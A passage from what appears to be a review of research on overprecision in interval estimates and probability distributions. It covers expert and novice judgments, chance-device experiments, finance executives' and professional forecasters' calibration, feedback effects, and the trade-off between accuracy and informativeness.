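Some researchers have argued that differences in knowledge and random errors in people's predictions could explain ordinary findings of overconfidence without any bias. *True overconfidence in interval estimates* tested this with knowledge questions, real financial time series and artificial charts. The study measured overconfidence by the amount of probability that each stated interval implied, rather than by counting hits and misses. It still found overconfidence in a task where people did not differ in what they knew, and it found that some people were consistently more overconfident than others. Both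 results are hard to explain if people are only making random errors around the right width.

### Experts and novices

Professionals answering questions about their own fields have had hit rates much like those of ordinary people. Yaniv and Foster suggested that the professionals might be making smaller errors but also giving narrower intervals, so that their hit rates did not reflect their greater knowledge. If their intervals had been as wide as other people's, smaller errors would have given them higher hit rates.

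McKenzie and colleagues tested this with their questions about the University of California, San Diego, and the information technology industry. The 92 students were experts on the university and novices on the industry, and the 43 professionals were the reverse. Because each person answered as both an expert and a novice, general differences between the groups, such as age or the share of men, did not distort the comparison.

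Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of students who came from San Diego. On these questions, experts' intervals were closer to the truth and narrower than novices' intervals. The experts' hit rate was 44% and the novices' was 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

For example, suppose a novice's errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and an expert's have a standard deviation of 15. If the novice gives an interval of plus or minus 11 points and the expert gives plus or minus about 8, both will have a hit rate of about 42%. For 90% confidence, the novice should have given plus or minus 33 points and the expert plus or minus 25. The expert is right to give a narrower interval than the novice, but both intervals are about a third as wide as they should be.

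The other half of the questions asked for quantities, such as the number of students or a company's revenue. Experts again made smaller errors than novices, but their intervals were no narrower. Their hit rate was 43%, compared with 36% for novices, and the difference was significant. So experts and novices had about the same hit rate only on the questions about percentages.

McKenzie and colleagues suspect the quantities were an exception. They think the students found it hard to give wide enough intervals for the industry questions because the correct answers were so large, averaging more than 27 billion. They did not test this explanation, and it probably doesn't apply to all the questions. Almost all of that average comes from two answers, the $189 billion that American businesses spent on software and IBM's revenue of $86 billion. Three other answers were in the millions, and the remaining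 five were below 150,000.

Önkal and colleagues (2003), whose results McKenzie and colleagues discuss, compared exchange-rate forecasts by professionals and well-informed amateurs. The professionals made better point predictions, but their 90% intervals were no narrower than the amateurs', and both groups had hit rates of 40% to 56% when forecasting a day or a week ahead. Across these comparisons, experts consistently made smaller errors but did not consistently narrow their intervals to match. Their hit rates never came close to 90%.

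People expect experts to have much higher hit rates than novices. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked them to predict the results. The students expected hit rates of about 75% for experts and about 48% for novices. They were nearly right about novices but far too optimistic about experts, including experts like themselves. They also correctly expected experts' intervals to be narrower and closer to the truth.

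An expert's narrow interval can therefore mislead the person who asked for it. In the example above, somebody who takes the expert's plus or minus 8 points as a 90% interval will find the true value outside it more than half the time. But if that person only wants to choose between the expert's estimate and the novice's, the narrower interval does indicate the better one. Yaniv and Foster raised the possibility of giving more weight to estimates with narrower intervals when combining several people's estimates. That would work only where people who know more give narrower intervals, as they did on the percentage questions. On the quantity questions, experts' intervals were no narrower than novices', so the weighting would not have favoured the experts.

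## Experiments with known distributions and with payoffs instead of stated intervals

The Nile has only one length, so researchers have no spread of true lengths to compare with the width of someone's interval. Some have therefore asked about things that vary in a known way, such as where a ball lands in a game of chance or how long people in a city take to get to work. Instead of asking for intervals, others infer how sure people are from their guesses when errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other.

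### Chance devices

In *Wide of the mark* (2015), Moore, Carter and Yang asked people to estimate the probabilities of outcomes from chance devices. One was a Galton board, on which a ball bounces down through rows of staggered pegs into one of the bins at the bottom. If the ball is equally likely to go left or right at each peg, it usually lands near the middle. With ten rows of pegs and 11 bins, it lands in the middle bin about 25% of the time and in one of the two end bins 0.2% of the time.

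People's distributions were too flat, with too little probability on the likely bins and too much on the unlikely ones. Most researchers had assumed that intervals miss so often because people's distributions are too narrow. But *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants' confidence intervals were still too narrow to be well calibrated. Moore and colleagues considered the two results paradoxical.

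### Two kinds of uncertainty

Soll, Moore and colleagues explain the paradox by distinguishing epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a person's lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what year Mozart was born. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation or chance in the world. Someone who understands dice can't predict the next roll of a pair, but knows that the chance of a 7 is 6 in 36.

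Many practical questions involve both. Patients who have the same operation recover differently, and a doctor may also be unsure how often complications occur. To be well calibrated, the doctor has to allow for the differences between patients and for possible errors in their own estimate of the complication rate.

The same is true of a Galton board if a person doesn't know exactly where the balls tend to land. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a normal distribution, and the person is unsure only about the centre, the distribution she should report has this variance:

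Variance needed = variance in the world + variance of her errors about the centre

Suppose the balls land with a standard deviation of 2 bins, and the errors in her guesses about the centre have a standard deviation of 3 bins. To account for both, her reported distribution needs a variance of 4 + 9 = 13, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 bins. If she reports a standard deviation of 2.5 bins, her distribution is wider than the true one, but her 90% intervals contain the ball only 75% of the time. If she matches the true spread exactly, they contain it only 64% of the time.

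In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) asked 115 people for 50% intervals for a quantity with a known distribution, the number on a bingo ball drawn from balls numbered 1 to 100. Any interval of 50 numbers had a 50% chance of containing the ball, so people did not need to widen their intervals to allow for putting them in the wrong place. The intervals contained the ball 65.8% of the time, so they were too wide. This fits Soll and colleagues' explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the same people's 50% intervals for the weights of strangers in photographs were also too wide, with a hit rate of 68.8%.

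*Wide of the mark* reports that people's distributions were less flat when they had experience with a device and when the question presented the uncertainty as epistemic.

### Three standards for one distribution

Soll and colleagues compared distributions about different subjects with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income or wealth inequality. Here it measures how concentrated a person's probabilities are in a few categories. It is 0 if every category gets the same probability and 1 if one category gets all of it.

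Their example is an imaginary judge who estimates the finishing time of a randomly chosen runner in the 2016 Boston Marathon.

| Finishing time (hours) | Judge's probability | Actual share of runners |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3:00 | 5% | 5.5% |
| 3:00–3:59 | 12% | 57.6% |
| 4:00–4:59 | 25% | 28.7% |
| 5:00–5:59 | 38% | 7.8% |
| 6:00 or more | 20% | 0.4% |

The calculation starts with the category the judge thinks most likely, adds the next most likely, and so on. Soll and colleagues define the coefficient by the area under the resulting curve, but for a set of categories it comes to the same thing as:

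Gini coefficient = 2 × (average of the running totals, leaving out the final 100%) − 1

The next table does this for the judge's probabilities and for the actual shares. It then adds up the actual shares again, this time in the order the judge chose.

| Categories included | Judge's probabilities | Actual shares, most common first | Actual shares, in the judge's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38% | 57.6% | 7.8% |
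| First two | 63% | 86.3% | 36.5% |
| First three | 83% | 94.1% | 36.9% |
| First four | 95% | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.395 | 0.689 | −0.121 |

(The coefficients come from unrounded shares.)

The judge's coefficient of 0.395 is well below the 0.689 for the actual finishing times, so her distribution is more spread out than the real one. By that standard she seems too cautious. The last column gives a third standard, the concentration that calibration requires. She gave a 63% chance to the two categories she thought most likely, but only 36.5% of the runners fell in them, so to be calibrated she should have given them 36.5%.

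Half the difference between the first and third coefficients gives her overprecision:

(0.395 − (−0.121)) ÷ 2 = 0.258

This is about 26 percentage points, which equals the average gap between her running totals and the actual shares in her order. The judge is therefore overprecise even though her distribution is wider than the real one, as people were with the Galton board.

The third coefficient is negative because the judge put more probability on slow times than on the 3:00–3:59 category, where most of the runners finished. No reported distribution can have a coefficient below 0. If she had given every category 20%, she would still have been overprecise by about 6 points, so she couldn't have become calibrated just by spreading her probabilities more evenly.

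Soll and colleagues preferred the Gini coefficient to the standard deviation because categories such as "6:00 or more" have no upper limit, and the standard deviation depends on assumptions about the values inside them. The Gini coefficient can also change with the number of categories and the points where the outer ones begin. It also ignores how far apart the categories are. If the judge had put her 38% on times under three hours and her 5% on times between five and six, her coefficient would have been the same.

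### What people add for their own ignorance

In the first of three experiments, 594 people answered online questions about American cities. They gave probabilities for a randomly chosen person's commuting time or education, a household's income, the price of a home, or a day's high temperature. They set sliders to show how likely each category was compared with the others, so the figures did not have to add up to 100. The researchers drew the cities at random from 40 large ones, so deceptive questions are unlikely to explain the results. They also told about half the participants the median of each distribution.

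| Participants | Gini coefficient of their distributions | Gini coefficient of the true distributions | Gini coefficient that calibration required | Overprecision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the medians | 0.437 | 0.403 | 0.212 | 11 |
| Told the medians | 0.433 | 0.406 | 0.266 | 8 |

Based on the results from the chance devices, Soll and colleagues had predicted that people's distributions would be wider than the true ones, but on average they were slightly narrower. The researchers had also predicted that people who knew the medians would give narrower distributions than people who didn't, since they had less to be unsure about. Those who knew the medians placed their probabilities more accurately, but spread them no less widely. People who didn't know the medians therefore made no visible allowance for their extra uncertainty.

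Soll and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people had failed to think about what they didn't know. The researchers told some of the 672 participants which category was the most common for the first three questions, then announced that they would stop. Others got this information only for the last three questions, for all six, or for none. The researchers also asked about people's "confidence" in each category instead of its "chances", because people associate "confidence" with their own knowledge. Neither gaining nor losing the information had a measurable effect on how widely people spread their probabilities.

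The third experiment separated what people believe about the world from how well they think they know it. Its 960 participants, who had all passed a short maths test, answered one of two kinds of question about the same cities, with five categories for each subject. One group estimated the percentage of cases in the most common category, whichever category that was. The other group chose the category they thought was most common, then gave the chance that a random case would fall in it.

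The second answer should be lower, because the person might choose the wrong category. Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of commuters in Austin are in the most common category and 15% are in each of the others. If she is 70% sure that she has chosen the most common category, the chance that her choice contains a random commuter is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 33%.

| Question | Average answer | Actual figure |
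|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the most common category | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance that a random case is in the chosen category | 41.0% | 28.0% |

People gave nearly the same answer to both questions. The answer was about right for the first and 13 percentage points too high for the second. On commuting times, for example, people estimated that the most common category held 43.0% of workers, and it held 43.4%. Those who had to choose a category estimated that it held 41.2%, but the categories they chose held only 25.7%.

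Soll and colleagues considered three explanations for overprecision: people might think that things in the world vary less than they do, overestimate how well they know the distribution, or recognise their ignorance but fail to widen their distributions enough. They favour the third. In the last experiment, half the participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that they had chosen, or could choose, the most common category. People who felt more ignorant did lower their probabilities. Each step down the scale went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance they gave to their chosen category, but only about 2 points in their estimates of the share in the most common category.

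People who were "not at all confident" that they had picked the right category gave it a probability 14 percentage points lower than others with the same rating gave to the most common category, and they were well calibrated. But people who were "extremely confident" gave their chosen category a probability 15 points higher than others with that rating gave to the most common category. This was an error, because no category can be more probable than the most common one, however confident people are in their choice. Soll and colleagues suggest that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. They also think people overestimate what they know about the distribution, so they keep part of the second explanation.

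### How well people match the spread in the world

People match the spread in the world on average, but less closely on individual topics. Among people in the first experiment who didn't know the medians, the coefficient for incomes was 0.418 when the true figure was 0.282, so they thought incomes were much more concentrated than they are. For temperatures it was 0.514 when the true figure was 0.600, so they thought temperatures were more spread out than they are. Across the five topics, people's average coefficients ranged only from 0.37 to 0.51, while the true ones ranged from 0.28 to 0.60.

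People may therefore report a moderately peaked distribution whatever the true one is. This would explain why their reports were too flat on the Galton board, where the true distribution has a tall peak. It also fits the results of *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (2019), in which Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues had people bid against a computer in an auction. The researchers told participants that the computer was equally likely to make any bid in its range, then paid them for reporting their beliefs about its bid. Most reported a peak inside the range, so their distributions were too concentrated.

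The categories may also have shaped the answers. The first experiment had suggested that people think incomes are more concentrated than they are. But in the third, which used fewer and different income categories, people underestimated the share of households in the most common category (they said 43%, and the actual share was 51%). In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin tested for such "bin effects" along with other errors. They found no coherent model that could fit both people's beliefs about random sequences and their beliefs about the distributions of outcomes. The distribution somebody reports for a chance device may therefore not be a stable belief that other questions would also reveal.

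If people feel obliged to use every bin, as Hu and Simmons argued about SPIES, their beliefs are narrower than the distributions they report. Soll and colleagues found overprecision even in the reported distributions, so that finding would still hold. But the close match between those distributions and the true spread could be partly produced by the method.

The design also assumes that people try to predict a random case. If someone instead drew the distribution she imagined, her answer would leave out her own ignorance, even if she was aware of it. The third experiment reduces this worry because it asked about the two things separately and trained people on the difference. The bonus formula also rewarded people for allowing for their ignorance, but in the first experiment the researchers did not explain the formula, and the average bonus was only 55 cents.

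### Confidence inferred from payoffs

Soll and colleagues acknowledge that sliders and numerical probabilities, like 90% intervals, are unfamiliar to participants, and that people's actions might reveal better intuitions.

Many everyday decisions show how sure a person is, even if the person never states a percentage. Suppose a woman thinks the drive to the airport will take 40 minutes, and she wants a 90% chance of catching her flight. If the errors in her travel time estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, she should allow about 59 minutes. If she allows only 46, she is acting as if the standard deviation were about 5 minutes, and she will miss about one flight in three.

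Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, used this principle to measure overprecision. They described the task in a magazine article that Curry (2013) excerpts at length in *I know I’m right (?)*. Participants estimated the high temperature in their own city on various past dates, and could win lottery tickets towards a prize. Everyone worked under three payoff rules:

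- Under the first, an estimate won if it was within a set margin of the true temperature, above or below.
- Under the second, it won only if it was correct or too high by no more than a set margin.
- Under the third, it won only if it was correct or too low by no more than a set margin.

The first rule gives no reason to guess high or low, so people's errors under it showed how much they knew. Mannes and Moore used these errors to calculate how far each person should move their estimates under the other two rules, and compared this with how far they did move them. A person who moves too little acts as if their errors were smaller than they are.

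People raised their estimates when only overestimates could win tickets and lowered them when only underestimates could, but they would have won significantly more tickets if they had adjusted further. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, a press release about the three studies, adds that people who were more confident in their estimates adjusted them less.

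This task doesn't require people to understand what "90% sure" means or to write down careful bounds, so confusion about percentages and carelessly written intervals can't explain the result. But the design assumes that people work out how far to shift their estimates and think it worth doing. Whether a small shift is good evidence of certainty depends on the payoffs. According to *The Perils of Being Overconfident* (2015), a blog column about the research, an estimate won under the first rule if it was within 3°F of the truth on either side, and under the other two if it was up to 6°F off on the permitted side.

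If the column is right, anyone whose uncertainty is symmetrical around a best guess should move their estimate 3°F away from that guess, however large the uncertainty is. When only overestimates pay, the winning temperatures run from 6°F below the estimate to the estimate itself, so adding 3°F puts the best guess in the middle of that range. The gain from moving differs between people. The next table gives the chance of winning for two people whose errors follow normal distributions.

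| Degrees added to the best guess | Standard deviation of errors 1°F | Standard deviation of errors 6°F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 34% |
| 1 | 84% | 36% |
| 2 | 98% | 38% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 38% |

Someone who believes her errors are tiny can stop at 2°F and still expect to win almost every time. But someone who knows her errors are large also has little reason to go further, because the third degree raises her chance of winning by only half a percentage point. Under these payoffs, people could move too little either because they are too sure of their guesses or because they see that moving further hardly helps.

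Mannes and Moore considered a related objection, that people stay too close to their best guess. They replied that people who were more overprecise on this task also tended to give more overprecise ordinary 90% intervals and to report more confidence in their knowledge of local temperatures. A general reluctance to move away from a best guess would not obviously produce these correlations. The correlations also suggest that stated intervals and actions reflect some of the same certainty, even though football fans' intervals hardly predicted their bets.

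Mannes and Moore also varied the feedback people got on their errors after each estimate, and the results gave further evidence that people's certainty affected how far they moved their estimates. Those who got no feedback expressed the most confidence and were the most overprecise. Overprecision disappeared only in a group whose feedback exaggerated their errors by a factor of 2.5. People may have believed only part of that feedback, so the result doesn't mean that they normally act as if their errors were 2.5 times smaller than they are.

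## Forecasts by executives and professional forecasters

Some surveys have collected forecasts from executives and economists for decades, with intervals or probabilities that show how sure the forecasters were. The organisers ask about the same things every quarter, such as next year's stock-market return, so they can't pick questions to mislead people. The forecasters later find out how wrong they were.

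### Finance chiefs and the stock market

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) draws on 40 quarterly surveys of American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives predicted the return over the next year on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also gave an 80% interval by stating a lower bound, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would fall below it, and an upper bound, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would exceed it. Only 36% of the 13,346 intervals contained the actual return.

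| Period | Return below the interval | Return inside | Return above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| June 2003 to November 2006 (calm markets) | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters with below-median expected volatility | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| Quarters with above-median expected volatility | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns covered 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval that wide. If returns follow a normal distribution and the intervals are well centred but only a third as wide as they should be, they would contain the return about 34% of the time, so narrowness alone could produce the low hit rate. The executives' intervals for the average annual return over ten years were closer to the historical spread, at 9.4 points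 wide compared with 12.4.

The executives widened their intervals only slightly when markets were volatile. Ben-David and colleagues measured expected volatility with the VIX, an index calculated from the prices of stock options. When the VIX rose by one standard deviation, or 9.4 points, the average interval widened by 2.2 points, almost entirely because the lower bound fell. If the standard deviation of annual returns rose by 9.4 points, an 80% interval would have to widen by about 24 points. The widening needed is smaller than that, because the VIX covers only the next 30 days and markets often calm down within a year. Still, the executives' hit rate was lowest when expected volatility was high.

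Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow intervals. In one survey, researchers asked executives how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of the executives came within a year of it. Those who missed by more than a year were not significantly more overprecise about the stock market.

A CFO's job isn't to predict the stock market, though, and the executives' forecasts had no significant relation to the returns that followed. In 2007, the researchers therefore also asked 331 of them for 80% intervals for the return on their own firms' new investments. These intervals implied an average standard deviation of only 5.3%, and executives who gave narrow intervals for the market tended to do the same for their own projects. The researchers didn't know how the projects turned out, so they couldn't calculate a hit rate and instead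 compared the 5.3% with figures such as the 36.5% volatility of public companies' returns on invested capital. That comparison probably exaggerates how much too narrow the intervals were, because a firm's average return over the lifetime of many projects should vary less than its return in a single year.

### One crash and thousands of misses

All the executives who answered the same survey were predicting the same number. In the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 CFOs gave an interval that contained the return over the next year, because the market crashed. Those 280 misses are little more evidence of overprecision than one miss would be. Alpert and Raiffa's 880 judgments of ten quantities have the same problem, but the executives' surveys also overlap, since forecasts made three months apart share nine months of the same outcome.

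Ben-David and colleagues used a standard statistical method to correct for the overlap, which gave the hit rate a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. If the 13,346 forecasts had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.4 points. In effect, they contain as much information about the hit rate as 38 independent forecasts. The rate is still more than five standard errors below 80%, so the overprecision is hard to explain by chance, but its size is much less certain than it would be with 13,346 independent forecasts.

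Covering more years reduces the influence of any one crash. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added 24 surveys, from late 2011 to 2017. Those years had no crash like that of 2008, but the hit rate was even lower, at 24%. Over the whole period, the executives' average forecast and the average return were both 5.0%, so the intervals were in about the right place on average.

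Boutros and colleagues also considered whether executives' forecasts missed because volatility changed in ways nobody could have foreseen. They predicted each year's volatility from past volatility and treated the difference between actual and predicted volatility as a surprise. Hit rates were lower when the surprise was larger, but the correlation was only −.29, so surprises account for less than a tenth of the variation in hit rates between surveys.

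Ben-David and colleagues cite a study in which 36.3% of Japanese executives' 80% intervals contained the return on their own stock market from 2000 to 2011. This shows that overprecision isn't peculiar to American executives. But the Japanese result isn't independent confirmation of the American one, because share prices fell in both countries in 2008 and many of the misses therefore have the same cause.

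### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks professional economists for forecasts of the American economy in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968. For some variables, the economists give a probability for each of several bins, as people do in SPIES. In May 2024, for example, they gave, on average, a 40% probability that one measure of inflation would be between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

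Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the forecasters were on average 53% confident of being right but were right only 23% of the time, which makes them overprecise by 30 percentage points. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Random error in the stated probabilities would produce some of the gap at 100% confidence, but it can't easily explain the average gap. Optimism doesn't explain the average gap either, because the forecasts showed little evidence of optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

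These averages combine forecasts for the near and the more distant future, and the horizon matters a great deal. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), an article by Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the size of forecasters' errors with the uncertainty they expressed from 1982 to 2022:

Overconfidence ratio = average of (squared error ÷ variance of the forecaster's distribution)

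A ratio of 1 means the errors were as large as the forecasters expected. For forecasts made one to two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4 for both economic growth and inflation. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval from a forecaster with a ratio in this range would contain the truth only about 48% to 64% of the time. For forecasts made less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so the forecasters were, if anything, underprecise.

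Forecasters also judged changes in their own accuracy better at short horizons. When a forecaster became more uncertain about the near future, their errors grew by about as much as they expected. At horizons of more than a year, changes in a forecaster's stated uncertainty were unrelated to accuracy.

Del Negro's standard errors, which allow for many forecasters being wrong about the same event, were large. For growth, the ratio was clearly above 1 only for forecasts made more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the 90% intervals around the ratio included 1 at every horizon. Leaving out the COVID-19 period didn't change the general pattern, though it changed the amount of overconfidence at long horizons. So there is good evidence that economists are overprecise about growth at long horizons, but weaker evidence that they are overprecise about inflation.

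The results also depend on how researchers turn a few bins into a full distribution. Del Negro found that his method and the usual one, which fits a particular type of curve to the bins, gave very different answers at long horizons. *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited* (Clements, 2025) discusses past findings that forecasters' probabilities don't always agree with the single best guesses they give in the same survey. When they disagree, at least one of the two may not be what the forecaster believes.

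A group can forecast well even when its members shouldn't be very sure of their own forecasts. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, Weitz (2026) compared probabilistic forecasts of economic growth by CFOs and professional forecasters. The CFOs disagreed with each other three times as much as the professionals did, but their average forecast was as accurate because their individual errors cancelled out.

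Suppose the average forecast of each group is wrong by 1 percentage point, and individual forecasts vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 points among professionals and 1.5 among CFOs. The typical error of an individual is then:

- Professional: √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.1 points
- CFO: √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8 points

A CFO would need a distribution about 1.6 times as wide as a professional's to be calibrated. The accuracy of the average therefore doesn't give any one CFO a reason to be confident.

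### Disease experts in a pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers asked experts and members of the public for 75% intervals for four outcomes, including infections and deaths by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that, on average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the experts' intervals. Members of the public, including those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, made larger errors and were more overconfident than the experts.

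The four outcomes come from a single pandemic that was worse than most of the experts expected, so one mistake about its severity could have caused most of the misses. The study's discussion compares this with the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which was less severe than experts had predicted. Experts' ranges were too narrow both times, which makes general pessimism or optimism a less likely explanation, though two outbreaks are limited evidence.

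### Whether feedback at work improves calibration

Boutros and colleagues studied 4,643 cases in which an executive gave an interval, could see the actual return a year later, and then gave a new interval. About 70% of the first intervals missed the actual return. After a miss, executives widened their intervals by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from 12.3. After a hit, they narrowed them by 5.6 points. Because misses were more than twice as common as hits, the average width stayed about the same.

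Some of this widening may be due to chance rather than learning. If the width of an executive's intervals varies at random, the narrowest ones will miss most often, and the interval that follows a narrow one will usually be wider even if the executive ignored the miss. Executives who widened their intervals after a miss still had a hit rate of only 29% the next time, compared with 19% for those who didn't.

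Boutros and colleagues grouped executives by the average width of their first four intervals, then measured how much they widened later intervals after an outcome fell outside one. The executives who started with the narrowest intervals, and so most needed to widen them, widened them least.

| Average width of first four intervals | Widening after a later miss |
|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 0.3 points |
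| 10 to 20 points | 1.5 points |
| Over 20 points | 7.4 points |

Executives became less responsive to their misses with experience. A miss on their first response led them to widen their intervals by about 3 points, but by the ninth response a miss had no effect. Boutros and colleagues explain both results with a model of Bayesian learning. In their model, someone who is very sure that the market hardly varies treats a large fall as a fluke, and each year of experience makes that belief harder to change.

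Merkle and Schreiber (2024), in *Learning to be overprecise*, found similar behaviour in more than 40,000 intervals that German financial experts gave over 20 years. The experts narrowed their intervals after hits and widened them after misses, but not by enough, and as a group they were overprecise throughout. Other predictions of Bayesian learning failed, however. Merkle and Schreiber think the results are better explained by self-attribution bias, the tendency to credit successes to skill and blame failures on bad luck.

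Deaves, Lei and Schröder (2019), in *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, found that less accurate German forecasters did not widen their intervals enough to make up for their larger errors. They made more extreme predictions, and their intervals missed more often. Campbell and Moore found that experienced economists were right more often than less experienced ones but were also more confident, so they were no less overprecise.

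Some other forecasters are much better calibrated. Boutros and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler, who suggested that weather forecasters are well calibrated because they get frequent feedback. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore and Swift, 2017) analysed a three-year tournament in which people predicted world events, and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%. But the participants gave probabilities for events described by the organisers, which usually leads to less overprecision than asking people to produce their own intervals.

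A likely reason for the difference is how much feedback people get. Someone who predicts tomorrow's temperature sees hundreds of outcomes a year, while a CFO who predicts annual returns sees the equivalent of one. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because executives could have looked up decades of past returns and seen how much they vary. The professions also differ in their questions, training and incentives, and nobody assigned people to them at random. The best evidence that feedback helps comes from laboratory training, which reduced misses but did not eliminate overprecision.

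### Reasons to sound sure

Professional forecasters may have reasons to seem more certain than they are. Clients might prefer a confident adviser, and a forecaster who makes a bold prediction will stand out if it comes true.

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, tested such motives against overconfidence by studying how professionals revise their forecasts. They found that forecasters revise too much, which either such motives or overconfidence could explain. But they also found that forecasters overreact to some public information and underreact to other public information, which existing theories could not explain. A model in which forecasters overrate their own information could explain both findings.

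Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, reached a similar conclusion from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They separated the part of each forecast revision that public information could explain from the rest. Forecasters overreacted to their private information at almost every horizon, which Adam and colleagues attribute to too much faith in it. Both papers concern forecast revisions, so they don't rule out that some economists also report distributions narrower than their actual beliefs.

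The CFOs had less reason to pretend to be certain. They didn't have to give their names, though about half did, and few people judge a CFO by her forecast of the S&P 500. Their intervals were also related to their firms' investment and debt. Firms invested an average of 8.7% of their assets each year, and the figure tended to be 0.6 percentage points higher when the CFO was one standard deviation more overprecise about the market's ten-year return. Firms whose CFOs were more overprecise about one-year returns tended to have slightly more debt.

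These relations are modest, and they may arise because firms that already invest heavily hire confident people. To check this, Ben-David and colleagues compared investment in the two years before and after a new CFO arrived. Investment rose more at firms whose new CFO was more overprecise about ten-year returns, but overprecision about one-year returns made no difference. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

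## Explanations for intervals that are too narrow

Psychologists agree that the intervals people produce are usually too narrow, but they disagree about why. People may prefer an informative interval to one that is more likely to contain the answer, remember too few cases, stay too close to a best guess, or overlook ways in which they could be wrong. A good explanation should also account for why people are less overprecise when they judge how likely a given interval is to contain the answer than when they produce one themselves, and why they often give much the same interval whatever confidence level the researcher requests.

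### Trading accuracy for useful answers

In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) describe John, who promises to be at a meeting at 5:00 pm, and Bill, who promises to be there "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15. Yaniv and Foster argue that John's error seems worse because he claimed more precision. But listeners also want precision. A forecast that next year's inflation will be between 2% and 20% is of little use, even though it will probably be right.

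Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, therefore proposed that people balance accuracy against informativeness. Their model gives each interval a penalty with two parts, and the lower the total, the better the interval:

Penalty = |truth − midpoint| ÷ width + α × ln(width)

The first part is the size of the error relative to the claimed precision. The second uses the natural logarithm of the interval's width, so it grows as the interval becomes less informative. α is the weight the reader gives to informativeness.

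In one test, the researchers told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, 140–150 or 50–300. Although only the wide interval contains the answer, 90% preferred the narrow one. The narrow interval's penalty is 1.4 + 2.3α and the wide one's is 0.06 + 5.5α, so the narrow one has the lower penalty if α is above about 0.4. In another test, people imagined being a senator whose two aides had estimated federal spending on education in 1987, one at $20 to $40 billion and the other at $18 to $20 billion. The answer was $22.5 billion, within the first aide's range, but most people preferred the second aide's estimate. That estimate has the lower penalty only if α is above about 0.6.

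Neither example isolates the effect of width, because the narrow interval also has the better midpoint. In the senator's case, the narrow interval's midpoint is $3.5 billion from the truth and the wide interval's is $7.5 billion away. People also don't always accept a near miss as accurate. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, showed people forecast ranges for floods and volcanic eruptions and asked how accurate the forecasts had been. People considered a forecast accurate if the outcome fell inside the range or on its boundary, and they judged a wide range equally accurate wherever inside it the outcome fell. So people may accept that a wide forecast was correct and still prefer to consult somebody who gives narrow ones.

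Now suppose a woman wants her own estimates to please readers like these. She doesn't know the truth, so the best she can do is minimise the penalty she expects. Widening her interval reduces the first part and increases the second, and the two balance when:

Width = expected error ÷ α

If she expects to be wrong by 12 years on average and α is 0.6, she should give an interval 20 years wide. With normally distributed errors, her intervals will contain the truth about 49% of the time, which is close to what researchers usually find. The rule also predicts that people will give wider intervals where they expect larger errors. It doesn't include a confidence level, so asking people for 99% intervals instead of 75% intervals should not change the widths they give.

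Other experiments suggest that people find it hard to suppress the wish to be informative. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers would be. People who knew little about a question often could not find an answer that was both precise enough to be useful and wide enough for them to be confident in it. Unless they could say "don't know", they tended to give an informative answer even though they lacked that confidence. Yaniv and Foster describe a study in which people read about somebody and predicted which group that person belonged to. They often chose a narrow category, such as the physics department, over the natural sciences, even though the wider category was certain to be right at least as often and, in one version of the study, paid more on average.

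One of Yaniv and Foster's results fits poorly with their explanation. The typical error was 0.70 times the width of the interval among people answering as if a friend had asked, but 1.08 times among people who had to be 95% sure. If stressing accuracy had any effect, it should have made people more cautious and so lowered this ratio.

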